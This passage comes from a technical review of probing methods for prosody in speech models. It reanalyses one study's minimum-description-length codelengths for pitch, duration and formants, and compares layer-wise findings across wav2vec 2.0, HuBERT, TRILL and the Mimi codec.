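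This assumes that a kilobit is 1,000 bits. Voita and Titov apparently count 1,024, since their compression figures match their codelengths only that way. Their 950,028 labels in 45 classes take 5.22 million bits with the uniform code, and dividing by their compression of 53.06 gives about 98,300 bits, which they report as 96 kilobits. If the 2021 study did the same, it had about 67,000 labels, and the power of two is a coincidence. Ratios between codelengths are the same either way.

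Relative to a uniform codelength of 65.54 kilobits, VQP's compression is about 1.17 for pitch, 1.20 for word duration, 1.07 for intensity and 1.04 for syllable count. TRILL reaches 1.20 for the third formant. Even the strongest results in the table are modest. For example, knowing VQP's vector for a word saves about 0.15 bits on a one-bit pitch label.

The four baselines may contain almost no information about this pitch label. Their pitch codelengths, between 63.49 and 63.88 kilobits, are nearly 2 kilobits shorter than the uniform code, but uneven class sizes could explain the difference. If 60 per cent of the words were on one side of the mean, the class-prior code alone would take 63.6 kilobits.

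The AUCs support the same conclusion, because AUC does not depend on class sizes. The probe on wav2vec 2.0 has an AUC of 0.546 for pitch and needs 63.88 kilobits. The probe on TRILL has nearly the same AUC for word duration, 0.544, but needs 65.40 kilobits. If the probe's scores for high and low words form two bell curves of equal width, and the classes are the same size, the estimated saving at an AUC of 0.546 is about 0.005 bits per label, or 0.3 kilobits in total. The code for pitch on wav2vec 2.0 is 1.7 kilobits shorter than the uniform code, so most of that saving must come from something else.

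Unequal classes are the simplest explanation, but one row of the table argues against it. Most words in running English speech have one syllable, so a split at the mean should produce unequal classes for syllable count as well. A 60/40 split would again allow a code of 63.6 kilobits, yet no baseline got below 65.48. Perhaps the researchers balanced the classes, for syllable count or for every feature. If they did so for pitch too, the missing 2 kilobits could have other causes:

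- Pitch may have had about 3 per cent fewer labels, because the tracker finds no pitch in some words.
- The tracker may have recorded those words as having a pitch of zero, which would put them all in the low class. A probe could then save nearly 2 kilobits by recognising words without voicing.

Under all three explanations, a probe with no information about the rise and fall of pitch would have a codelength of about 63.6 kilobits. Relative to that figure, VQP shortens the pitch codelength by 7.8 kilobits instead of 9.8, and its compression falls from 1.17 to 1.14. VQP's lead over the baselines is unaffected, since every model had the same labels.

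The first formant shows the opposite mismatch. VQP's AUC of 0.574 is higher than any baseline's AUC for pitch, but its codelength of 65.58 kilobits is slightly longer than the uniform code. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that AUC would shorten the code by at most 0.8 kilobits. The probe could easily have lost that much in the early blocks, before it had enough examples to predict well. VQP's vectors probably contain a little information about the first formant, but not enough to offset the bits lost while the probe learned to extract it.

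### Why the baselines scored so low on pitch

An AUC of 0.546 for pitch in wav2vec 2.0 is surprisingly low. Tanibata and colleagues decoded relative pitch well from every layer of the same model, though they used single-frame probes and a different score. In *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, Meza, Ferrer and Riera (2026) describe the model as encoding prosody mixed with speaker identity and linguistic content. The main text of the 2021 study does not specify several choices that could explain the difference.

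The study's main text doesn't specify which version of wav2vec 2.0 or which Transformer block it used. Chiu and colleagues found pitch easiest to classify in early layers and tempo in late ones, so any single layer would disadvantage one of the two. The same problem applies to TRILL. *Towards Learning a Universal Non-Semantic Representation of Speech* (2020), which introduced TRILL, tested both the top layer and an earlier one, layer 19. On one task the top layer scored 60.4 and layer 19 scored 74.0.

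The labels describe words, but most of the baselines produce many vectors per word, so pooling also matters. Weston and colleagues averaged the vectors over time for the speaker verification test, but the main text does not say how they pooled them for the acoustic features. Averaging discards the number of vectors, which could by itself explain the near-chance scores on word duration. VQP, by contrast, receives each word and its pause as a separate clip whose length is part of the input.

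TRILL's timescale is too coarse for words. It takes in 960 milliseconds of audio at a time, as *Comparing Supervised Models And Learned Speech Representations For Classifying Intelligibility* (2021) explains, so a 400-millisecond word fills less than half its window. Its training also favours what stays constant from one moment to the next, such as the speaker's voice, over pitch that changes with every word.

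The audio and the labels may also have been mismatched. VQP is given recordings shifted to a median pitch of 150 hertz, but it is unclear from the main text whether the baselines were given the shifted recordings or the originals. Suppose a man with a median pitch of 110 hertz says a word at 130, and a woman with a median of 200 says one at 180. After the shift, his word is at 177 hertz and hers is at 135. If the labels came from the shifted audio, his word would be labeled high and hers low. In the originals, her word is higher, so a probe that simply read off pitch from a baseline given those recordings would get both labels wrong.

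Everson and Ostendorf's later work shows how much the definition of the pitch target can matter. In *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning* (2026), they trained a linear layer to predict the logarithm of F0 in each frame and measured squared error rather than codelength. The error was 0.056 for HuBERT's last layer and 0.027 for the basic version of their own prosody encoder. When they shifted every true and predicted contour to an average of zero, the errors were 0.011 and 0.012. Average pitch was therefore harder to predict from HuBERT than from their encoder, but pitch movement could be predicted about as well from either. Because HuBERT is closely related to wav2vec 2.0, this result makes it less likely that wav2vec 2.0 simply lacks relative pitch.

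The formant labels may have favoured the baselines. The pitch shift stops a probe from predicting the pitch label by recognising the speaker's sex, but the formants have no comparable adjustment. Women's formants are higher on average, so with a single threshold for everyone, a probe can use speaker identity to predict the formant labels, and TRILL's training encourages it to represent speaker identity.

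The patent application also calls the formants "shifted" without explanation. If the pitch shift moved the whole spectrum, the effect would be even larger. The average F3 that Cartei and colleagues measured would rise from 2,609 to about 3,260 hertz for a man with a median pitch of 120 hertz, and fall from 2,917 to about 2,190 hertz for a woman with a median of 200 hertz. The label would then depend mostly on how far the researchers had shifted each voice. So the baselines may have scored better on timbre than on pitch partly because the timbre labels still allowed the speaker shortcut and the pitch labels didn't.

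The size of the vectors could affect the comparison too. TRILL's layer 19 gives 12,288 numbers, a distilled version gives 2,048, and VQP gives 768. The main text doesn't describe the probe for the acoustic features, but the researchers used a network with 256 hidden units for the benchmark tasks. If they used the same network here, its first layer had about 3.1 million weights for TRILL's layer 19 and about 197,000 for VQP, and the larger probe may well have needed more examples.

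The main text also omits where the blocks ended, which recordings the labels came from, and whether each speaker's words were kept together. It reports one number per cell, with no measure of variation across seeds or word orders. The 8-kilobit gap on pitch would be unlikely to disappear in repeated runs, but the gaps of 0.06 and 0.07 kilobits on the two rates could easily be noise.

### Pitch and duration inside VQP

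In a second set of probes, Weston and colleagues tested each of VQP's three quantizers, the full encoder output that combines them, and the Transformer output, which represents VQP in the first table. The numbers are codelengths in kilobits.

| Feature | Quantizer 1 | Quantizer 2 | Quantizer 3 | Encoder output | After the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 63.01 | 50.04 | 63.07 | 42.13 | 55.78 |
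| Intensity | 59.15 | 59.58 | 61.49 | 50.01 | 60.97 |
| Number of syllables | 60.23 | 64.29 | 64.15 | 51.29 | 63.13 |
| Articulation rate | 65.00 | 65.25 | 65.17 | 62.19 | 65.12 |
| Speech rate | 64.71 | 64.48 | 64.57 | 60.20 | 64.88 |
| Syllable duration | 65.29 | 65.49 | 65.53 | 61.32 | 65.47 |
| Word duration | 51.36 | 57.35 | 59.41 | 14.55 | 54.58 |
| First formant | 65.86 | 65.65 | 65.96 | 64.24 | 65.58 |
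| Second formant | 65.64 | 65.62 | 65.65 | 65.28 | 65.60 |
| Third formant | 65.71 | 65.70 | 65.66 | 65.44 | 65.71 |

The encoder output has the shortest code for every feature. The code for word duration is 14.55 kilobits, a compression of about 4.5, with an AUC of 0.988. The code for pitch is 42.13 kilobits, a compression of about 1.56. These results are much stronger than those in the comparison with other models, where the researchers used the Transformer output.

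After the Transformer, the code for word duration grows from 14.55 to 54.58 kilobits, which erases nearly four-fifths of the saving. The code for pitch grows from 42.13 to 55.78 kilobits. The increase in vector size from 30 to 768 numbers may have slowed the probe's learning, but it cannot fully explain the longer codes, because the AUC also falls on the last block, where the probe has the most training data. It drops from 0.988 to 0.749 for duration and from 0.870 to 0.742 for pitch.

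Weston and colleagues suggest that "raw" prosodic information becomes more abstract after the Transformer. A plausible reason is that the Transformer is trained to predict hidden words from their neighbours, and the loss does not reward it for keeping the exact duration or pitch of a word it can see. The main text gives no codelengths for the Transformer's intermediate layers, so it is unclear where the change happens.

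A short code for acoustic features did not make the vectors more useful for other tasks. The researchers also tested VQP on five classification tasks, including depression, sarcasm and persuasiveness. The average AUC was 0.633 for the Transformer output and 0.591 for the encoder output, even though pitch and duration are far easier to read from the encoder output. The four baselines scored poorly on pitch but had average AUCs between 0.632 and 0.689.

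### Does each quantizer hold a different part of prosody?

The study's abstract states that the product quantizer "naturally disentangles" the parts of non-timbral prosody. In the discussion, Weston and colleagues write that rhythm and tempo were easiest to predict from the first quantizer and pitch from the second, and they describe this as a separation of time from frequency. They could not interpret the third quantizer. The patent application makes the stronger claim that the quantizer separates the three non-timbral components of prosody.

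The single-quantizer columns are the easiest part of the study to interpret. Each quantizer has only 32 outputs, so 65,536 labels give an average of about 2,000 words per output. A probe needs to learn little more than the share of high words for each output. Learning these shares should therefore add little to the codelength, which should be close to the uncertainty that remains once the output is known.

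Pitch fits the claim best. Its description length is 50.04 kilobits with the second quantizer and about 63 with the first and third, barely less than the 63.6 that a probe might reach with no information about pitch. Syllable count also fits, at 60.23 kilobits with the first quantizer and more than 64 with the others.

The remaining features fit this pattern less well. Intensity has nearly the same codelength in the first two quantizers, and its codelength in the third isn't much longer. Speech rate has its shortest code in the second quantizer, not the first, and none of the three encodes any of the rates or syllable durations well. Word duration has its shortest code in the first quantizer, but the second and third also save 8 and 6 kilobits on it. The third quantizer saves more on word duration than on any other feature.

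The encoder output provides a stronger test. Compared with the uniform code, the three quantizers separately save 14.2, 8.2 and 6.1 kilobits on word duration, a total of 28.5, but together they save 51.0. If the three outputs were independent of one another among long words and among short words, the joint saving could not exceed 28.5. A large part of the information about duration must therefore lie in combinations of outputs. For example, output 7 of the first quantizer might mean a long word when it occurs with output 3 of the second, but a short word when it occurs with output 12.

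The same happens on a smaller scale with pitch. The first and third quantizers reveal almost nothing about pitch on their own, but adding them to the second shortens the code from 50.04 to 42.13 kilobits. So although the second quantizer carries most of the pitch information, deleting its output would not be enough to remove pitch from VQP, and keeping all the pitch information would require all three quantizers.

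Weston and colleagues acknowledge one such combination. They note that the full encoder output predicts the rates better than any single quantizer does, because the rates require both syllable and duration information. They call the rates "well represented" in the full output, but the codelengths of 60.20 and 62.19 kilobits correspond to compressions of only 1.09 and 1.05.

"Partial specialisation" would describe these results better than "disentanglement". The patent application gives a division into pitch, pause length and word rhythm as an example, but the probes can't confirm it because the word duration label includes both the word and the pause. Separate labels for the two would show whether one quantizer specialises in pauses. The tables come from a single trained model, so they don't show whether pitch would again be concentrated in one quantizer if training started from different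 weights.

### Did VQP learn to leave out timbre?

VQP's codelengths for the second and third formants are at or slightly above the uniform code, and even the encoder output's codelengths are only 0.3 and 0.1 kilobits below it. The vectors clearly contain almost nothing about these formants. This is mostly a result of the preprocessing rather than of learning, because the researchers had already removed every frequency above 250 hertz, so VQP had no direct access to the formants.

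The small amount of timbre information that remains fits this account. The encoder output saves 1.3 kilobits on the first formant, with an AUC of 0.609, and less on each higher formant. Weston and colleagues suggest that the reduced audio still carries some spectral information, or that formants are linked with pitch in a way that the pitch shift did not remove. They also say that the second quantizer, which is best for pitch, predicts the formants. It has the highest AUC of the quantizers for the first formant, at 0.555, but its codelength of 65.65 kilobits shows no compression.

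It is also unclear how much of the positive result comes from training. Once the audio contains little besides a tone at the speaker's pitch, even random convolutional filters may respond differently to high-pitched and low-pitched words, and to long and short ones. The main text gives no codelengths for a VQP with random weights or for a probe trained directly on the reduced audio.

The researchers tried to give the four baselines the same limited input by filtering the benchmark recordings at 500 hertz and restoring them to 16,000 samples a second. The average AUC on the five tasks fell to between 0.466 and 0.534, close to chance. Similar probes showed that the baselines had lost the non-timbral features as well as timbre, although pitch and loudness were still in the audio. Weston and colleagues attribute this to the filtered recordings being too different from the speech the baselines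 were trained on.

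## Comparing layers and models

A codelength describes one layer, and the 2021 study reported one codelength per feature for each of the four existing models. A long code could therefore mean that a model doesn't encode the feature, or that it encodes the feature in a different layer from the one probed. A layer profile, which gives the codelength at every layer, can distinguish the two.

### Building a layer profile

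The procedure holds everything constant except the layer:

1. The researcher runs each recording through the model once and saves the output of the convolutional encoder and of every Transformer block. The frames of each word are pooled the same way at every layer.
2. The labels, the word order, the blocks, the probe, its random seed and the list of weight-decay settings stay the same throughout.
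3. The researcher computes one online codelength per layer.
4. The same calculation on an untrained network with the same architecture gives a baseline for each layer.
5. Repeating steps 3 and 4 with several word orders shows which differences between layers are reliable.

For a model with 12 blocks, using ten word orders means computing 260 codelengths (13 layers × two networks × ten orders), which takes about as much training as 260 ordinary probes. The following invented profile for 1,000 pitch labels shows why the baseline matters.

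| Layer | Trained network, bits | Untrained network, bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 530 | 560 | 30 |
| 3 | 510 | 650 | 140 |
| 6 | 540 | 720 | 180 |
| 9 | 610 | 750 | 140 |
| 12 | 700 | 760 | 60 |

Pitch is easiest to read from layer 3, where its code is shortest, but training shortened the code most at layer 6. Layer 0's code is nearly as short as layer 3's, almost entirely because of the architecture. When a deeper layer has a shorter code, its block has either made the information easier to read or moved it in from other frames. It can't have added information about the recording, because it computes its output entirely from the output of the block below.

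In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) computed online codelengths for five tasks, such as labelling grammatical relations, at every layer of the text models BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. In all three, compression started low, rose towards the middle and fell again near the end. Compared with BERT, XLNet concentrated the information in earlier layers and ELECTRA in later ones. All three have 12 layers, and Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the peaks differ because the models were trained on different tasks. The best layer of one speech model may likewise be a poor choice in another.

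The centre of gravity summarises a feature's profile as the average layer number, weighted by compression. This works badly for features with low compression, because a layer that encodes nothing still has a compression of about 1. Suppose a feature has a compression of 2.0 at layers 0 to 3 and 1.0 at layers 4 to 12. Its centre of gravity is 4.9, even though the probe finds nothing at that depth. Weighting by the bits saved instead puts the centre at 1.5.

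To compare whole models, the researcher can use the best layer of each. The message should then include the choice of layer, which adds 3.7 bits for 13 layers and 4.6 for 25. These extra bits hardly matter for a large dataset, but they could change the result of a close comparison on a few hundred words.

### Why layer-mixing weights mislead

Researchers can use less compute by training a single probe on a weighted sum of all the layers. The probe learns the weights during training, and researchers take a large weight as a sign that the layer holds a lot of information about the feature.

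But a layer's weight also depends on how large the numbers in that layer are. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, it can make the same contribution with a tenth of the weight. If the weights have to add up to 1, those two layers would get 0.09 and 0.91 despite contributing equally.

Fayyaz and colleagues measured vector lengths in BERT and XLNet on 500 tokens (words or parts of words). BERT's lengths were similar across layers, but XLNet's input layer had far shorter vectors than the rest. An earlier study had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input layer to work out which phrases refer to the same thing. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the input layer's large weight may only have compensated for its short vectors.

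Rescaling every layer before mixing removes this distortion, but each layer's weight still depends on which other layers are in the sum. Neighbouring layers often carry much the same information, so training can split the weight between them almost arbitrarily. Computing a separate codelength for each layer avoids both problems.

### Pitch in early layers, tempo in late ones

None of the speech studies below computed codelengths. The page for *ASR_probing*, a software framework for running MDL probes on speech recognisers, links to an accompanying paper but gives no layer-by-layer results.

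Probe scores such as F1 may not rank models the same way codelengths do. On the task of matching phrases, for example, Fayyaz and colleagues found a slightly higher F1 for XLNet than for BERT (91.34 against 91.17 per cent) but a clearly lower compression (3.97 against 4.58). This disagreement may arise partly because the F1 scores came from mixed layers and the compression from the best single layer.

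Chiu and colleagues made the broadest speech comparison, covering eleven models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, UniSpeech-SAT and WavLM families. They trained an MLP probe with 500 hidden units on the averaged vectors of 212,400 utterances. Speaker identity had 1,327 possible values, while pitch, tempo and energy had three levels each.

| Attribute | Best layer, six models with 12 blocks | Best layer, five models with 24 or 48 blocks | Accuracy at the best layer |
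|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0–1 | 0–1 | 93.5–96.0% |
| Energy | 1–11 | 2–12 | 68.5–77.0% |
| Speaker identity | 0–9 | 3–7 | 76.0–100% |
| Tempo | 9–11 | 15–48 | 84.5–89.5% |

The contrast between pitch and tempo holds in every model. Which layer is best is much less certain, because the test set had only 200 utterances. At 94 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3 percentage points. Chiu and colleagues also picked each best layer by its score on those same 200 utterances, which favours layers that scored well by chance. WavLM-Large, for instance, scored 77.0 per cent on energy in the test set but 67.8 per cent at the same layer on 23,603 validation utterances.

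Averaging over frames removes the number of frames, so the probe could not have found tempo by measuring the length of the utterance. The averaged vectors must carry something related to speed. Speaker identity mostly became harder to decode towards the final layers, but in some of the larger models it became easier again near the end.

The early peak for pitch fits the results of *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, which studied the convolutional encoder alone. The study fed the encoder sounds made by adding sine waves and found that its output carried the fundamental frequency, formants and amplitude in fine temporal detail.

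### Absolute and relative pitch

"Pitch" in these results can mean absolute pitch, a frequency in hertz, or relative pitch, a position within the speaker's own range, and the two have different profiles. Tanibata and colleagues measured both on the same recordings. For relative pitch, they used the high-or-low labels described earlier. For absolute pitch, they used an MLP probe to predict F0 in hertz for each voiced frame and scored it by R², the share of the variation in F0 that the predictions explain.

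Absolute pitch was easiest to read from layer 1 in both models, with an R² of 0.92 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.89 for HuBERT. In the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0, R² fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Relative pitch was easiest to read from layer 5 of wav2vec 2.0 and layer 7 of HuBERT, although every layer came close to the best score. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the middle layers recode pitch in a more abstract form.

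R² can be put on the same scale as a codelength. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve of constant width, the saving over a code that knows only the overall distribution of F0 is

−½ log₂(1 − *R*²)

bits per label. An R² of 0.92 corresponds to 1.8 bits, and an R² of 0.68 to 0.8. These figures leave out the bits needed while the probe is learning, so an online code would save less.

A probe can also reach a fairly high R² for absolute pitch without following the melody. Suppose half the frames come from men who average 120 hertz and half from women who average 200, with a standard deviation of 30 hertz within each group. A probe that recognised only the speaker's sex would reach an R² of 0.64, not far below that of the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0. These layers also score well on relative pitch, which shows that they encode more than the speaker's sex.

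The same study followed the profiles through training. By 10,000 steps, the lowest layers already had an R² of about 0.82 for absolute pitch, and layer 1 was best at every checkpoint. For phonemes, the best layer differed between HuBERT's two training stages, the second of which starts a new network from random weights with different targets. After 250,000 steps, the best layer was layer 5 in the first stage and layer 9 in the second. Because the number of steps was the same, Tanibata and colleagues attribute the shift to the new targets. A linear probe showed the same shift, but both results come from a single copy of each model.

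Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *INSIDESSL*, used linear probes on read English. F0 was again easiest to predict from the early layers. Prediction worsened gradually in WavLM and HuBERT, more sharply from about layer 3 in data2vec, and markedly towards the end of wav2vec 2.0. Phonemes were easiest to predict from layers 7 and 8 of WavLM and HuBERT, but from layer 4 of data2vec.

Their paper also reports a "compression" for each layer, which has nothing to do with codelengths or labels. It is based on the entropy of the layer's own vectors:

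*E* = −Σ λᵣ log λᵣ

where λᵣ is the share of the vectors' total energy along direction *r*. If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is 2 bits. If one direction has nearly everything, the entropy is close to 0, and Sadok and Alameda-Pineda call the layer strongly compressed. A layer can be compressed in this sense and still give a long code for pitch, if the few directions it uses are unrelated to pitch.

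Entropy fell steeply at layer 11 of the smaller wav2vec 2.0. A decoder trained to rebuild spectrograms from another layer also stopped working well there, so the last two layers of this model seem to be organised differently from the rest. Across layers, pitch scores correlated at 0.77 with entropy and at 0.82 with curvature, which measures how sharply the vectors change direction from frame to frame. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda write that pitch depends strongly on both, but all three quantities tend to fall with depth, so they would correlate even if none affected the others.

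De la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024), in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, studied what speakers use pitch for. They trained linear probes on single frames of telephone conversations and tested them on different speakers. On English wav2vec 2.0, probes for stressed syllables did best at layer 8 and probes for accented syllables (those made prominent in the phrase) at layer 9. Probes for Mandarin tone did best at layer 8 of a Mandarin model. F0 in hertz was hardest to predict around layer 7, except that prediction was even worse at layer 11 of the English model.

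They conclude that the model's categories of stress and tone do not depend on tracking F0 accurately. The results may support only a narrower conclusion, because the middle layers could represent stress partly through pitch relative to the speaker's usual level, which a regression on F0 in hertz would miss. Stress also affects vowel quality and duration, and a probe could use the word's identity, so the peak at layer 8 is only indirect evidence about pitch.

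| Study | Probe and score | Target | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | MLP, accuracy | Pitch level of an utterance | 0–1 |
| Tanibata and colleagues | MLP, R² | F0 of a frame in hertz | 1 |
| Tanibata and colleagues | MLP, F1 | Frame above or below the speaker's median | 5 (wav2vec 2.0), 7 (HuBERT) |
| Sadok and Alameda-Pineda | Linear regression | F0 | Early layers |
| De la Fuente and Jurafsky | Linear, F1 | English stress and accent | 8 and 9 (wav2vec 2.0) |

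### Comparing layers without a probe

*Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) compares layers without training anything. Its test uses three recordings, A, B and X. A and B come from one speaker and contain the same speech sounds with different prosody, such as "permit" as a noun and as a verb. X comes from another speaker and has the same prosody as A. A layer passes if its vectors for X are closer to those for A than to those for B.

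The researchers align the two sequences of frames with dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes them to find the best match, and then average the distance between matched frames. This preserves the order of the frames, so a rise and a fall remain distinct, whereas averaging the frames into one vector may lose that distinction. But the stretching also removes much of the difference between fast and slow speech, so the test is unsuitable for tempo.

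Researchers tested every layer of 17 models on English stress (15 word pairs), Japanese pitch accent (23 pairs) and Mandarin tone (2,310 pairs). Guessing gives an error rate of 50 per cent. At its best layer, even the weakest model made fewer errors on English stress than native listeners (26 against 29 per cent). Listeners made fewer errors than the best model on Japanese (9 against 19 per cent) and Mandarin (2 against 5 per cent).

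The English result may depend largely on vowels. People and models both did best on pairs such as "project" and "conduct", where the unstressed vowel weakens, so the distance between the recordings reflects vowel quality as well as pitch and loudness.

A layer may fail an ABX test and still give a short codelength for pitch if pitch accounts for only a small part of the distance between two recordings. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a probe can use one direction that carries pitch and ignore the other 767, whereas the ABX distance includes them all. A good ABX score shows that prosody is prominent in the layer, which matters for uses that rely on distances, such as clustering.

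### Did wav2vec 2.0 and Mockingjay really lack pitch?

The 2021 probes for pitch reached an AUC of only 0.546 on wav2vec 2.0 and 0.558 on Mockingjay. Shah, Singla and colleagues probed the same two models for more than 40 features in *What all do audio transformer models hear?* (2021). They averaged each layer's output over time, trained regression probes on the averages and reported the error at every layer for targets including mean pitch and speaking rate.

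The two studies measured different things. A regression probe can predict mean pitch partly from cues to the speaker's sex, which the pitch shift in the 2021 study largely prevented. A model could therefore score well on an utterance's mean pitch and badly on the 2021 labels.

This can't be the whole explanation for wav2vec 2.0, because Tanibata and colleagues also removed the difference between speakers and still got F1 scores of at least 0.80 at every layer. For the same reason, an unlucky choice of layer is not enough. Layer 11 or 12 would have been a poor choice for absolute pitch, but none of the twelve blocks came near chance on relative pitch. (The larger wav2vec 2.0, which the 2021 study may have used, was not part of that experiment.)

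Averaging over frames is also an unlikely cause on its own, because the 2021 label depended only on a word's median pitch, not its contour. Chiu and colleagues averaged over whole utterances and still classified pitch with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

The labels were also not too noisy to predict, since VQP's encoder output reached an AUC of 0.870 on them. A more plausible explanation is the possible mismatch described earlier, in which the labels came from the shifted audio but the other models received the original audio. Their probes would then have had to estimate each speaker's usual pitch before predicting the labels.

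Accounting for a speaker's pitch range is feasible when the model processes a whole sentence, and Tanibata and colleagues' probes did so even for speakers absent from their training data. It is harder when researchers cut out each word first, because the model then has only a few hundred milliseconds of audio from which to estimate the range. Sun and colleagues measured how such cutting affects probes for Japanese pitch accent. The error rate at the best layer was typically 9.4 percentage points lower when the models processed the whole sentence than when they processed isolated words, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

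The combination of isolated words and unshifted audio is the most plausible of these explanations, but even then the AUC should have been well above 0.546, because a single word usually reveals the speaker's sex, which gives a rough idea of their usual pitch. Another problem, such as badly aligned words or a poorly trained probe, may have contributed.

An experiment on one corpus could separate these causes. It would use the 2021 labels and compute a layer profile for wav2vec 2.0 with isolated words and with whole recordings, each in an original and a shifted version, for a total of 52 codelengths across 13 layers. Until someone runs it, the 2021 figure is weak evidence that wav2vec 2.0 does not encode pitch. The question is more open for Mockingjay, because none of the later layer profiles described here include it.

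### Pitch patterns in an audio codec

Many spoken dialogue systems process audio through a neural codec, which turns sound into a short sequence of discrete codes and back. The encoder of one such codec, Mimi, produces a vector of 512 numbers every 80 milliseconds. Mimi then replaces this vector with entries from eight fixed lists, called codebooks, much as VQP does with its three quantizers.

Codebook 0 approximates the vector directly, and its designers trained it to match WavLM, so people often call it "semantic". Codebook 1 separately approximates the same vector, and codebooks 2 through 7 each encode the error left by the previous one. A comparison of codebooks therefore resembles a layer profile, except that codebooks 0 and 1 work in parallel.

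Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, looked for nuclear tunes, the pitch patterns at the end of a phrase that help distinguish a question from a statement. They used 4,656 recordings of short sentences with eight different tunes. For each final word, they took a weighted average of the vectors, reduced its dimensions and trained a linear probe, which they scored by accuracy. Two settings let the average favour the beginning or the end of the word, so it could keep some of the timing that a plain average loses.

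The linear probe identified which of eight tunes was spoken 31 per cent of the time from Mimi's vectors before quantization. Its accuracy was 45 per cent on five broader groups that people reliably tell apart, and 74 to 89 per cent on three two-way distinctions, such as rising against falling. A nonlinear probe raised the score on the five groups by about a quarter, which suggests that some of the tune information is present in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

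Codebook 1 gave better results than codebook 0 on every task. Vigneaux and Cole take this as evidence against calling codebook 0 "semantic", since intonation carries meaning and a semantic codebook should represent it best. The codebook scores may be somewhat too low, because the researchers tuned the probe's settings on the unquantized vectors and reused them for the codebooks. This affects all the codebooks, but perhaps not equally.

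In *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) studied phonemes in the same codec without training a probe. They counted how often each code occurs with each phoneme and divided the mutual information between the two by the entropy of the phonemes. This ratio is the share of the class-prior codelength that knowing the code would save someone who already knew which phonemes go with each code. Codebook 0 scored 0.84, and the other seven scored between 0.56 and 0.67. Saloev and colleagues conclude that information about phonemes is spread over all eight codebooks.

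There is too little data to support this for codebooks 1 to 7. The researchers used two sentences, one read by 58 speakers and the other by 55, and analysed them separately. The first sentence gives at most 2,436 codes, while each codebook has 2,048 entries. An entry that occurs only once "predicts" its phoneme perfectly, whatever it represents. If the codes were spread evenly over the entries and were unrelated to 25 equally common phonemes, the score would still be about 0.8.

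Shuffling the codes shows how much of a score comes from this effect. For codebook 0, the shuffled score was 0.22 for one sentence and 0.29 for the other, so its actual score of 0.84 is well above chance. Saloev and colleagues report no shuffled scores for the other codebooks, and those could be much higher if the codebooks use more of their entries. An online code would not have this problem, because it has to encode a phoneme before the probe can learn which entry goes with it, so an entry that occurs only once would save nothing.

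## Whether a codelength measures information

In the invented layer profile above, the pitch labels took 530 bits at layer 0 and 510 at layer 3, although layer 3 cannot contain more information about pitch. By the data-processing inequality, a fixed computation *g*, such as the blocks between the two layers, cannot add mutual information:

*I*(*y*; *g*(*x*)) ≤ *I*(*y*; *x*)

### The objection from information theory

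*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* uses this inequality to question whether probing makes sense. The argument assumes that the text model BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context. The vectors then determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever the model has learned. The same reasoning applies to speech. If no two recordings produce the same output at a layer, that layer contains as much information about pitch as the waveform, even if its weights are random.

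The paper also concludes that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however large. A probe's loss gives only a lower limit on the mutual information, and a better probe brings the limit closer to the true value. This advice contradicts Hewitt and Liang, who preferred probes that are bad at memorising.

The results of the paper's own experiments were far from what this theory predicts. The researchers compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, on part-of-speech labels in eleven languages. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information as fastText's. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits per label lower, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute the negative results to limited training data. They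 accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

The inequality also applies only to a layer's whole output, whereas most speech probes use a single frame or an average over frames. Averaging can erase the difference between a rise and a fall in pitch, but it doesn't if a later layer marks every frame as part of a rise or part of a fall. The averaged vector from that layer then contains more information about the contour than the averaged vector from an early layer.

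In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) tested the objection on XLS-R, a 24-layer multilingual speech model. They cut out single words, averaged each word's vectors and trained probes to tell 76 words apart. They estimated mutual information from the probes' loss and did not compute codelengths. With a linear probe, the estimate peaked in the middle layers. Retraining the rest of the model together with the classifier gave a higher estimate, and an MLP probe gave one in between. They conclude that the later layers still held information about the words, but in a nonlinear form that the linear probe could not extract.

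### Information that a given probe can use

The usual reply is that total information was never the quantity of interest. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans although nobody can read it. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family *V* of permitted predictors. Usable information is the reduction in the lowest loss the family can reach once its members receive the representation *x* instead of an empty input ∅:

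*I*ᵥ(*x* → *y*) = min E[−log₂ *f*(*y* | ∅)] − min E[−log₂ *f*(*y* | *x*)]

Each minimum is over all predictors *f* in *V*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a layer stores pitch in two numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and a word is high-pitched when their signs match. The mutual information between the layer and the pitch label is 1 bit, but a linear probe can do no better than guess, so its usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear probe can read the label from the sign of the product. Usable information rises to 1 bit, while mutual information stays the same. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the transformation only makes existing information more usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational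 Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes representations like the first layer's, with high total but low usable information.

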